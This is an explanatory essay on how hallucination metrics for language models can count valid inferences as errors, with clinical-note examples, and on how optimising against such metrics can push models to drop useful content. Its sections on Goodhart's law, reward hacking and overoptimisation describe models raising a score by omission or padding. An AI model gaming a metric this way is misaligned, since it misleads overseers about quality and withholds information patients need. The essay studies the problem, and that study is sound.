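# How penalising hallucinations can suppress valid inference in language models

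## What a hallucination metric measures and how it can punish valid inference

Large language models sometimes make claims that are false or that their source material does not support. Researchers call these claims hallucinations, and developers use hallucination metrics to score a text by how many it contains. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and some researchers train models to improve them. But good writing often contains valid inferences, which are claims that the source never states but that a competent reader would rightly draw from it. If a metric counts valid inferences as errors, training a model to improve its score may teach the model to leave them out.

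*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper from the medical-software company Augnito, includes the transcript of a consultation and the note that a language model wrote from it. The patient has had burning pain in his upper stomach for three weeks, mostly after meals and at night. He has taken ibuprofen nearly every day for six months, not always with food, and he mentions that his father had ulcers. The doctor orders a test for the bacterium H. pylori, says that it can cause ulcers, stops the ibuprofen and starts a drug that protects the stomach lining. The doctor never diagnoses an ulcer, but the model's note lists "peptic ulcer disease" in its assessment.

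A clinician reading this note would find that line useful because it names the condition that best explains the tests and the treatment. "Suspected peptic ulcer disease" would have been more exact, since the test results were still to come. The note's real faults are that it gives the patient's age as 54, which appears nowhere in the transcript, and changes "smoked for about fifteen years" to "15 pack-years", a measure that depends on how many cigarettes he smoked a day, which he never said. A checker that accepts only what someone said aloud would count the ulcer, the age and the pack-years equally as hallucinations.

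### How the checking works

Most metrics for long texts follow the procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out for biographies. A person or a model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A checker compares each atomic fact with a chosen knowledge source, here Wikipedia, and labels it supported or not supported. The score of a single response is then a simple fraction:

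score = atomic facts that the source supports ÷ all atomic facts in the response

A model's overall score is its average over the prompts it answers, excluding those it declines. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. Subtracting the score from one gives a hallucination rate.

Newer versions use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a pipeline in which OpenAI's o3 model lists the factual claims in a response, and further copies of o3 take the claims in batches of ten, search the web and mark each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI also compared another of its graders with human checkers, and the two agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did, so the 25% disagreement rate is not an estimate of how often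 the grader wrongly flags claims.

For a summary or a medical note, the source is the document or the conversation. The Augnito researchers told their first judge to extract every claim from a note and mark as hallucinated anything the conversation did not directly state. Under that rule, "nausea without emesis" counts as a hallucination because the patient said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" counts as one because he used the brand name, Zestril. So does the plan to treat H. pylori without penicillin, although he had reported a rash from penicillin. The standard treatment includes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, so leaving that plan out of the note could harm him.

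The procedure assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether a source supports a fact. Min and colleagues state this assumption openly, and chose biographies partly because it roughly holds for dates, places and jobs. It holds much less well for inference. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to label suspect passages in machine-written summaries, and gave them two extra categories: "questionable", for cases on which people may differ, and "benign", for unsupported content that knowledge or reasoning backs up and that a reader would accept. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.75 on the clear cases and 0.58 when the questionable ones were included, so human labels do not settle whether a source supports a claim. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that marks hallucinated passages within longer texts, reports that some of the marked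 passages detectors appeared to miss were acceptable paraphrases or modest inferences.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful when it agrees with the source the model was given, and factual when it agrees with the world. In an example from Bao and colleagues, a passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that calls water odourless is factual but unfaithful. *D-Score* (2026) notes that, similarly, when a system answers from retrieved documents, a true claim counts as unsupported if it does not follow from the retrieved passages.

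Researchers also sort hallucinations by their relation to the source. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a hallucination intrinsic when it contradicts the source. For example, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary gives 2021. A hallucination is extrinsic when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In their example, an article reports that trials of a Covid-19 vaccine have begun, and the summary adds that China has begun them. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that extrinsic content can be true and even helpful, but most researchers treat it with caution because a reader cannot verify it from the source.

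Valid inferences look much like extrinsic hallucinations, and a crude checker will treat the two as the same. But *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential account of the two types of hallucination, expressly excludes paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document from its definition. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) has an everyday example, in which a summary correctly says that three fugitives were involved in an incident, though the article never gives the number. "Three" is not a hallucination by the 2020 definition, so a checker that flags it is stricter than the concept it is meant to measure.

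There was a decent reason for strictness, because Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were erroneous. A checker that treated unsupported additions as wrong would usually have been right. But their summarisers were far weaker than current models, and the figure covers only content that annotators had already judged impossible to infer from the article. The finding is therefore a reason to suspect additions from outside the source, but not to flag content that follows from it.

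### Precision, coverage and two separate faults

Precision is the share of an output's claims that are correct. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of the relevant correct content that the output includes. Suppose ten things belong in the stomach patient's note, six that someone said outright and four that a clinician would infer. A long note contains the six statements, three of the inferences and one invention. A short note contains only the six statements.

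| | Long note | Short note |
|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 10 | 6 |
| Correct claims | 9 | 6 |
| Precision | 90% | 100% |
| Coverage | 90% | 60% |
| Claims that a literal checker flags | 4 | 0 |

The literal checker gives the short note a perfect score, although the note lacks a third of the correct content in the long one. Three of the four flags on the long note are false flags, meaning valid claims that the metric counts as hallucinations. The metric also does not penalise a note for leaving out correct content (omission blindness), so the short note loses no points for its missing inferences.

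Fixing one of these faults does not fix the other. The judge instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), for example, cover answers to factual questions. Under these instructions, a claim does not contradict the reference answer just because it is missing from it, and correct additions are not hallucinations. This should reduce false flags. But the instructions also class an incomplete answer as incorrect rather than as a hallucination, so a hallucination rate computed this way still does not count omissions.

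A metric can penalise omissions and still count unverifiable claims as errors. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) retrieves documents on a question, extracts the facts that an answer should contain and measures how many the answer covers, so omissions lower the score. But its precision score also penalises every claim that the retrieved documents don't support, including claims they never mention. Claims that the documents neither supported nor contradicted outnumbered both supported and contradicted ones for every model and dataset tested. GPT-4o-mini's precision was 13% on a set of 183 biographies, whereas human annotators working for Min and colleagues gave the older ChatGPT 58% on a set of the same size from the same benchmark. The procedures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that limited evidence in the retrieved documents explains a good part of the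 low figure.

A claim can be wrongly marked as unsupported even when it involves no inference. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 facts that annotators had marked as unsupported and attributed three to annotation error. In one case, the fact that a man had worked for a newspaper appeared on the newspaper's Wikipedia page but not on his.

A metric can be designed to avoid both faults. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) presents one for image captions, in which the judge counts an extra claim as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it, and counts missing facts separately. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot with 31 physicians, doctors reviewed notes by hand using a form that also listed omissions and hallucinations as separate error types. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger review of 12,999 sentences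 by Asgari and colleagues, who found an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%, so a metric that tracked only hallucinations would have missed the more frequent error.

Most research on long factual answers measures precision, which ignores omissions, and a smaller body of work measures recall, as *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) observes. Min and colleagues warned that a model could raise its score on their own metric by declining more often or by stating fewer facts. Company reports vary. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives the percentage of claims with an error and the percentage of responses with at least one, but no measure of coverage. The response-level figure particularly penalises long answers. If every claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 18% of ten-claim answers will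 contain an error, and about 55% of forty-claim answers will.

A year earlier, OpenAI had published something closer to a coverage figure. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that accompanies the GPT-5 card, shows the number of correct claims per response alongside the error rate. The newer models had lower error rates but also made somewhat fewer correct claims: gpt-5-thinking had 4.5% incorrect claims and 7.2 correct ones per response, against 12.7% and 7.7 for o3, while gpt-5-main had 9.6% and 5.9, against 12.9% and 6.8 for GPT-4o. These models differ in many ways besides their training on hallucinations, so the drop in correct claims has no single obvious cause. The count also doesn't show whether the lost claims were worth having.

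### How a score becomes pressure on a model

A hallucination score has no effect until someone acts on it. The easiest way to act is to revise the prompt, the instructions given to the model with its task, and keep whichever wording draws the fewest flags. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that prompt wording was crucial to the quality of AI-written notes. Developers can also generate several outputs and keep the one with the fewest flags, or save checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) and release the one that scores best.

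Training alters the model itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model to make the preferred output more probable relative to the other. If a hallucination metric determines which output is preferred, the model becomes less likely to produce whatever the metric flags.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2024) describes the common version, in which the reward comes from a second model that has learned to predict human preferences. A judge's score can also serve directly as the reward. The ClaimDiff-RL researchers had their model write eight captions for each image, scored each caption with a judge, and trained the model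 to favour captions that scored above the average for that image. For GPT-5, OpenAI graded responses for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and used the grade as a reward in training. OpenAI also reports training the models to hallucinate less, but does not report using its hallucination score as a reward.

Each of these routes makes the score a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the accurate and useful text they want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target.

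### The claim under test

The argument that hallucination metrics suppress valid inference has three steps: the metric flags valid content, optimisation reduces the number of flags, and the easiest way to reduce it is to remove valid content.

To measure whether a metric flags valid content, researchers can have competent readers check the same outputs. When the Augnito researchers did this, their literal judge flagged 35% of claims on average, while human annotators flagged 10%. Scoring a model before and after training shows whether optimisation reduces flagging. When the ClaimDiff-RL researchers trained a captioning model on a single overall score from a judge, hallucinations fell quickly.

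The Augnito researchers warn that penalties may suppress reasoning that a patient's care depends on, but they trained no model to test this, so in the medical case it is still a prediction. A model might instead lower its score by dropping inventions, or by rewording an inference so that it passes ("symptoms consistent with an ulcer"). As the table above shows, the literal metric does not favour deleting inventions over deleting valid inferences. Deleting the one invention from the long note improves its rate from four flags in ten claims to three in nine, and deleting any one of the three valid inferences improves it by the same amount.

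The captioning experiment already provides some direct evidence about omissions in general. As hallucinations fell, missing facts rose and the captions became much shorter. But the researchers did not check whether the judge behind that overall score had been flagging valid claims, so the result is evidence about omission blindness and does not show the effect of false flags. Most training experiments on hallucination have the same limitation.

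## Why a penalty removes valid content

A fictional example shows how a hallucination penalty could remove valid content from a note even when the judge catches nearly every fabrication. The note makes 30 claims. Twenty repeat what someone said in the consultation, and the judge wrongly flags these 2% of the time. Eight are valid inferences, which the judge flags 80% of the time because nobody said them. Two are fabrications, which the judge flags 95% of the time.

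On average the judge raises 20 × 0.02 + 8 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.95 = 8.7 flags, so the measured hallucination rate is 29%. The true error rate is 2 in 30, or 6.7%. These numbers are made up, but the literal judge in the Augnito study overshot the human annotators' figure by a similar margin.

| Version of the note | Claims | Expected flags | Measured rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 8.7 | 29.0% | 6.7% |
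| Without the fabrications | 28 | 6.8 | 24.3% | 0% |
| Without the inferences | 22 | 2.3 | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Without either | 20 | 0.4 | 2.0% | 0% |

Deleting the inferences lowers the measured hallucination rate far more than deleting the fabrications does. But the note without inferences still contains both falsehoods and omits eight things a clinician would want to know. A developer who chose between the two notes by score would pick the worse one.

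Deleting one fabrication lowers the rate more than deleting one inference does, to 26.7% rather than 27.2%. The inferences matter more to the total only because there are more of them. Deleting any three lowers the rate to 23.3%, which is already below the rate after deleting both fabrications. Even with a much better judge, deleting all the inferences would score better than deleting both fabrications, as long as the judge flagged more than about 32% of inferences.

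### A fixed price per flag

If a reward counted only flags, an empty note would score perfectly. A more sensible reward adds up the value of the claims and subtracts a price for each flag:

reward = total value of the claims − λ × number of flags

The developer sets λ (lambda), the penalty for each flag. A claim with value v and flag probability p adds v − λp to the expected reward, so removing it raises that reward whenever v < λp, or equivalently v/p < λ. λ is therefore a single cut-off on the ratio v/p, and no choice of λ can separate two kinds of claim that have the same ratio.

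Suppose the reward credits every claim in the example with a value of 1. The ratio is then 50 for stated facts, 1.25 for inferences and about 1.05 for fabrications. Only a narrow range of λ, between about 1.05 and 1.25, would remove the fabrications and keep the inferences. A higher λ would also remove the inferences, and a lower one would leave the fabrications in.

That window disappears if the value term scores a fabrication 19% higher than an inference, because the two ratios are then equal. If the difference is any larger, raising λ removes the inferences before the fabrications. This could easily happen, because fabrications often supply precise details that seem informative, such as the "15 pack-years" in the stomach patient's note. Giving fabrications no value would avoid the problem, but the value term would then have to detect them, which is the hallucination judge's role.

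The ratio also treats trivial and vital content alike. A stated fact worth 0.1 with a 2% chance of a flag has a ratio of 5, and so does an inference worth 4 with an 80% chance. The first might be a remark about the weather and the second advice to avoid penicillin, but the reward gives a model the same incentive to keep each.

### When the score is a rate

Published hallucination scores are usually rates. If a note has N claims and F expected flags, deleting a claim with flag probability p changes the rate from F/N to (F − p)/(N − 1). The new rate is lower exactly when p > F/N, so deleting a claim improves the score whenever the judge is more likely to flag it than the note's average claim, regardless of the claim's value.

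This makes the cut-off stricter as the note improves. In the original note the average is 29%, so deleting a claim with a 20% chance of a flag would raise the rate. Now suppose a note contains only the 20 stated facts and the eight inferences, and a much fairer judge flags 5% of inferences. The rate is 2.9%, and deleting all the inferences still lowers it to 2.0%, the rate for stated facts. The pressure to delete them is weak because the gain is small, but it remains until the judge is as lenient with inferences as with stated facts.

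By the same algebra, adding a claim lowers the rate whenever its flag probability is below the average. Adding 20 more stated facts to the original note, however pointless, brings the rate from 29% to 18.2%. That is a larger drop than deleting both fabrications would produce, even though the note still contains every falsehood. Matching the effect of deleting the inferences would take 66 such facts. Penalising the rate can therefore reward padding as well as omission, and researchers have seen models pad long answers in training.

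Making a note longer never lowers a plain count of flags or the chance that a response contains at least one flagged claim, so switching from a rate to either measure removes the reward for padding. But the switch also strengthens the reward for brevity, because under both measures, deleting any claim that carries some risk of a flag improves the score, even if the claim is a stated fact with a risk of 2%.

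### An accurate judge

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the model has to write its claims without knowing for certain which are true. If it is right about a kind of claim with probability c, the judge will flag those claims with probability 1 − c. If each claim earns a reward v and each flag carries a fixed penalty λ, keeping a claim raises the expected reward only if c > 1 − v/λ. When v is 1 and λ is 4, the model gains by dropping every claim that it is less than 75% sure of.

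If a model could make ten claims, each with a 70% chance of being true, on average seven would be true and three false, and the expected reward would be higher if the model dropped all ten. Whether dropping them is a mistake depends on how much harm a false claim does. A false claim adds 1 to the reward and its flag subtracts 4, so each one lowers the reward by 3. If a false claim does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the ten claims do more harm than good and the model should leave them out. If it does only twice as much harm, the ten claims do more good than harm, and the penalty leaves the reader worse off by removing seven true statements along with the three false ones.

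When a model is scored on its error rate, the confidence cut-off for keeping a claim depends on the model's own record and has no connection to the harm an error would cause. A model with a 5% error rate improves its score by dropping every claim it is less than 95% sure of. For every 20 claims it is 90% sure of, it discards 18 true claims to avoid two errors.

The penalty also discourages valid inferences more than stated facts when the judge is accurate, because a writer can usually be surer of what someone said than of what follows from it. But hedging can avoid the penalty. "Suspected peptic ulcer disease" is accurate even if tests later rule out an ulcer, so a judge that grades claims as worded would not flag it. For short factual questions, a similar cut-off determines whether a model should answer or say "I don't know", and researchers have simulated how much is lost when a model abstains.

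An accurate judge therefore protects any inference that the model makes with high confidence, but a literal judge does not, because it flags undisputed inferences as often as doubtful ones.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

People usually explain results like these by Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's version is narrower because it concerns a relationship that held until someone tried to exploit it.

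Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising for a metric can fail. In the simplest, regressional Goodhart, a score equals real quality plus random noise, so the best-scoring note out of many is probably a good note that also happened to get a lenient reading. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any imperfect metric.

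It is also fairly mild. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out its size for the case where quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. Each unit of extra score then brings, on average, this much extra quality:

variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality and noise vary equally, half of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, so quality still rises with the score. This result depends on the kind of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model with other kinds and finds that very large errors, if they are common enough, can make score and quality negatively correlated among the top scores. A hallucination rate is less prone to this because it can't go below 0% or above 100%, which limits the size of the errors.

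Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a range where the usual relationship between a measure and its goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds beyond its design limits. Similarly, a hallucination judge's scores might track quality well among ordinary notes but poorly among very short ones, which differ mainly in what they leave out.

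In causal Goodhart, someone changes the metric without changing the thing it is supposed to reflect, as when a teacher alters students' grades. Padding a note with safe facts is a close parallel. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, British officials in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. The equivalent here would be a model that learned to word its fabrications so that the judge missed them.

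The removal of valid inferences fits these headings only loosely. The closest match is a subcase that Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, in which something other than the goal also affects the metric. In the 30-claim note, inferences account for 6.4 of the 8.7 expected flags and fabrications for only 1.9.

### What a measure leaves out

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot easily measure. Strong incentives for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, so the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

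This result depends on the tasks competing for the employee's time and attention. A language model does not have to divide its effort this way, but accuracy and coverage still compete because the same sentence can be clinically useful and at risk of being flagged. If the model deletes the sentence to avoid the flag, it also removes the useful content.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a related theorem. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but an AI system's proxy objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of every attribute. A resource constraint limits the combinations of attributes that are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value.

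Under these assumptions, if the optimisation converges, it drives every attribute that the proxy omits to its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes.

An omitted attribute can reach its floor without leaving the person much worse off, so the paper's stronger result needs two further conditions. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low floor. Optimising any incomplete proxy then pushes the person's utility below any level chosen in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender whose four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and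 community well-being. Optimising any proxy containing only two of these eventually made the person worse off than at the start.

The attribute omitted from a hallucination metric is coverage. Coverage is lowest in an empty note, which also gives the lowest plain count of flags. But an empty note can do only limited harm, so the theorem's prediction of unlimited harm doesn't apply. The theorem also assumes that the proxy rises with each attribute it includes, so it helps explain omission blindness but not what happens when the judge flags valid inferences as errors.

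Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The system can hold the omitted attributes constant while it improves the others, or the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals. For medical notes, a developer could require that coverage not fall during training, or could pause periodically to check which claims the judge was flagging. The first remedy needs a measure of coverage, and a measure that counted only stated facts would not show that inferences had disappeared.

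### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a definition that covers both faults. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a language model is a policy for choosing words.

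The paper's main example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it may neglect the kitchen, but no increase in its reward can make the house dirtier overall. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores better for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would prefer the second.

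The test used for the robot's set of rooms also applies to a note, which is a set of claims. The metric is hackable if it ranks even one pair of notes in the opposite order to a clinician. In the 30-claim example, the note without inferences gets a better measured rate than the note without fabrications, but a clinician would rank the note without fabrications higher.

The robot example also shows the problem with counting things equally when their values differ. Suppose the attic and bedroom are worth 2.5 together and the kitchen is worth 3, but the reward counts each room as 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom then scores 2, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, even though the kitchen is worth more. Most hallucination metrics count claims this way, so an inference that prevents an allergic reaction counts the same as a remark about how the patient travelled to the clinic.

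Skalse and colleagues prove that when the available policies include all possible mixtures of probabilities, a proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks every policy just as the true reward does. This is roughly the situation of a language model, because training adjusts its probabilities continuously, though the proof covers only finite environments and a simple class of rewards. For a finite set of policies, such as a handful of saved checkpoints, safe but imperfect proxies always exist, although a particular hallucination metric may not be one of them.

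Nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, so knowing that a metric is hackable does little to predict whether a model will exploit it. Skalse and colleagues point out that training may never reach the outputs on which the two rewards disagree. Hallucination metrics are more worrying because deleting the inferences from the original note one at a time lowers the measured rate at every step. A model could therefore reach the worse note through a series of small changes, without needing to find a rare and elaborate strategy.

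### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called these the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold reward. Then they optimised language models against these proxies and tracked how the gold reward changed.

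They tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of that divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

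best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

α describes how fast the gold reward grows at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the reinforcement-learning curve does so at about 2.7 times the distance of its own peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

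Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards, but a larger language model peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller one. Gao and colleagues also added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In their experiments, it worked much like stopping training early.

Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise cannot explain why the gold reward eventually falls, because quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were better throughout a proxy's training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helped.

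These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, and later research has qualified the findings. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. They found it in 19.3% of their experiments, so it is common but far from inevitable. They also derived an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, and bounded how much reward the rule can lose.

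*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reports a larger benefit from penalties than Gao and colleagues found. In its language-model experiment, the original model had a true reward of 16.37, as judged by a larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a chi-squared divergence penalty raised it to 16.94. Such penalties can therefore make training on a proxy slightly helpful instead of harmful, provided that the proxy tracks quality reasonably well to begin with.

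In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a new scaling law from information theory. They tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained from models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and outperformed other formulas. The basic finding still holds that true performance can level off or decline past a certain amount of optimisation.

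All these curves describe proxies that are broadly right at first, which a literal hallucination judge might not be. In Gao and colleagues' formula, the judge's α could be close to zero or even negative, and quality would then fall from the first step of training.

### Goodhart's law or the wrong objective

Goodhart's law may describe only part of the problem. Of the 8.7 flags the judge raises on the original note, 6.8 are false. This is ordinary measurement error, since nothing has been optimised yet. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, describes Goodhart's law as a "misspecification-amplifying effect". On this view, the misspecification is there before optimisation begins, and optimisation makes it matter more.

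Laidlaw and colleagues count a metric as a reasonable proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward across the original model's outputs. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was for the original model. If the correlation was never positive, the metric was the wrong objective.

For the medical notes, the test's result depends on the model. Suppose a true claim adds 1 to a note's value, a fabrication subtracts 5, and the numbers of inferences and fabrications vary independently from note to note. With the flag probabilities in the example, fewer flags correlate with better notes only if the variance in the number of inferences is less than about six times the variance in the number of fabrications. A weak model that fabricates a lot in some notes and little in others would probably pass the test, but a strong model that rarely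 fabricates could fail if it draws more inferences in some notes than in others.

A metric that is a fair proxy for one generation of models can be the wrong objective for the next, even if no one has trained a model to optimise it. This may partly explain what happened in summarisation, where strict checking made more sense for the weaker models of 2020.

It also matters whether training removes fabrications or inferences first. With the same values, the original note is worth 18. Removing its fabrications raises this to 28, and then removing its inferences lowers it to 20. Karwowski and colleagues call this rise and fall Goodharting. It isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because 20 is still better than 18, but it would be if each fabrication lowered the note's value by less than 4. If training removes the inferences first, the value falls from 18 to 10 without any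 early improvement.

The remedy depends on whether training removes fabrications or valid inferences first. If fabrications go first, stopping at the right moment or penalising large changes to the model could preserve most of the gain. If valid inferences go first, training does harm from the start, and only a better judge will help. Checking a sample of flags before training will expose a faulty judge, but detecting a later loss of valid inferences requires continued checks during training.

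In the example, the score becomes more accurate under optimisation, the opposite of what Strathern's slogan suggests. The measured rate starts 22 points above the true error rate and ends only about one point above it, because the inferences that the judge used to misjudge are gone. A developer who compared the judge with human labels only after training would conclude that it worked well.

### What the argument assumes about the learner

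The two rules show which changes a score rewards. Whether a model makes those changes also depends on several aspects of how it learns.

To drop one kind of claim before another, the model has to tell them apart. Inferences may be easier to recognise than fabrications, since they tend to appear in predictable places, such as the assessment section of a medical note, and often come with words like "likely". The model may not be able to distinguish a fabrication from a fact it remembers. If so, training could remove the inferences first, even though the judge flags fabrications slightly more often. A model that can detect when it is making something up would be more likely to drop the fabrications first.

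The model must also learn which claims caused the flags. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, survey current training methods and find that the model typically receives one reward at the end of a complete response. Nearly all methods use that reward to adjust the whole response, without estimating how much each part contributed. If the judge's decisions are independent, the number of flags on the 30-claim note varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.3. One inference adds only 0.8 flags on average, so comparing two notes reveals little about its effect, which becomes clear only over many samples. A reward for each claim would reveal that effect much sooner, which could help or harm.

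Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally. If the original model nearly always includes a diagnosis in its notes, it will have few examples of notes without one to learn from. Choosing the best of several outputs has the same limitation, since it can't select a note the model didn't generate. A penalty for moving away from the original model restricts the changes further. These limits affect how far the model moves in the direction the rules push it.

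The arithmetic also treats each claim as something a model can delete without affecting the rest. In a real note, the suspected ulcer explains why the doctor stopped the ibuprofen. Without that inference, the treatment plan might make less sense, and a reward that included overall quality might penalise the omission.

The most important assumption is that the model deletes an inference instead of rewording it. Suppose an inference is worth 1 and the judge flags it 80% of the time, while a more careful wording, flagged only 10% of the time, is worth 0.9. With a fixed penalty λ per flag, the careful wording beats the original once λ exceeds about 0.14, and it beats deletion until λ reaches 9. Between those values, the model does best by rewording the inference. But this works only if the judge flags the careful wording less often. A judge that flags everything the patient and doctor did not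 say aloud would flag "symptoms consistent with an ulcer" about as often as "peptic ulcer disease", so rewording would gain almost nothing.

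## How often hallucination metrics flag valid inferences

In the 30-claim example, the judge flagged 80% of valid inferences, but that figure was made up. The Augnito study, *Beyond Literal Summarization*, comes closest to measuring the real rate. Its researchers collected 100 anonymised transcripts from cardiology, dermatology, family medicine and other specialties, and had a language model write a note from each. Two LLM judges and human annotators then checked the notes.

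The researchers sort the claims in a note into five tiers, the second of which has two parts.

| Tier | Kind of claim | Example | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct statement | The patient reports a headache and the note lists a headache | Supported |
| 2a | Paraphrase | "Pain after every meal" becomes "post-prandial pain" | Supported |
| 2b | Brand and generic names | Glucophage becomes metformin | Supported |
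| 3 | Inference | Burning stomach pain and antacid use become "likely" peptic ulcer disease | Supported |
| 4 | Speculation | The patient reports no family history and the note gives a family history of diabetes | Hallucinated |
| 5 | Contradiction | The patient denies drinking and the note mentions alcohol | Hallucinated |

Tiers 4 and 5 overlap, since a family history that the patient has just denied is also a contradiction. The boundary between tiers 3 and 4 matters more, because that is where a checker has to decide whether an unstated claim follows from what people said.

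### The two judges

The literal judge accepted only what someone had directly stated. The inference-aware judge had instructions to accept tiers 1 to 3, and for each claim it also received matching entries from a medical knowledge base of clinical terms, diagnostic codes and drug names. It worked through five steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Search all the facts from the consultation for a direct mention, a synonym or a paraphrase.
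3. If there is one, mark the claim as supported and stop.
4. If not, ask whether the claim is a reasonable inference, a standard summary phrase or a medical term for something stated. If so, mark it as supported and stop.
5. Otherwise, mark it as hallucinated and give a specific reason.

On average, the literal judge flagged 35.2% of a note's claims, the inference-aware judge 9.1% and the human annotators 10.4%. If the humans were right, at most 10.4 of every 35.2 literal flags were correct, or about 30%, and even that assumes the literal judge caught every error the humans found. At least 70% of its flags were therefore false. Put another way, it flagged at least 28% of the claims that the humans accepted. (Both figures treat the notes as equally long.)

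The 28% figure covers valid claims of every kind, and the researchers do not break it down by tier. The rate for inferences alone could be much higher. If half of the valid claims were direct statements and the literal judge flagged none of them, it would have flagged at least 55% of the rest.

The researchers do list individual verdicts for the patient with stomach pain. The two judges disagreed on ten of the claims, and five of those disagreements involve only vocabulary. Besides the brand name and "emesis", the literal judge rejected "retrosternal radiation" for burning that goes up into the chest, "postprandial and nocturnal pain" for pain after meals and at night, and the medical names for symptoms the patient had denied. A judge with a good medical dictionary could accept all five without allowing any inference.

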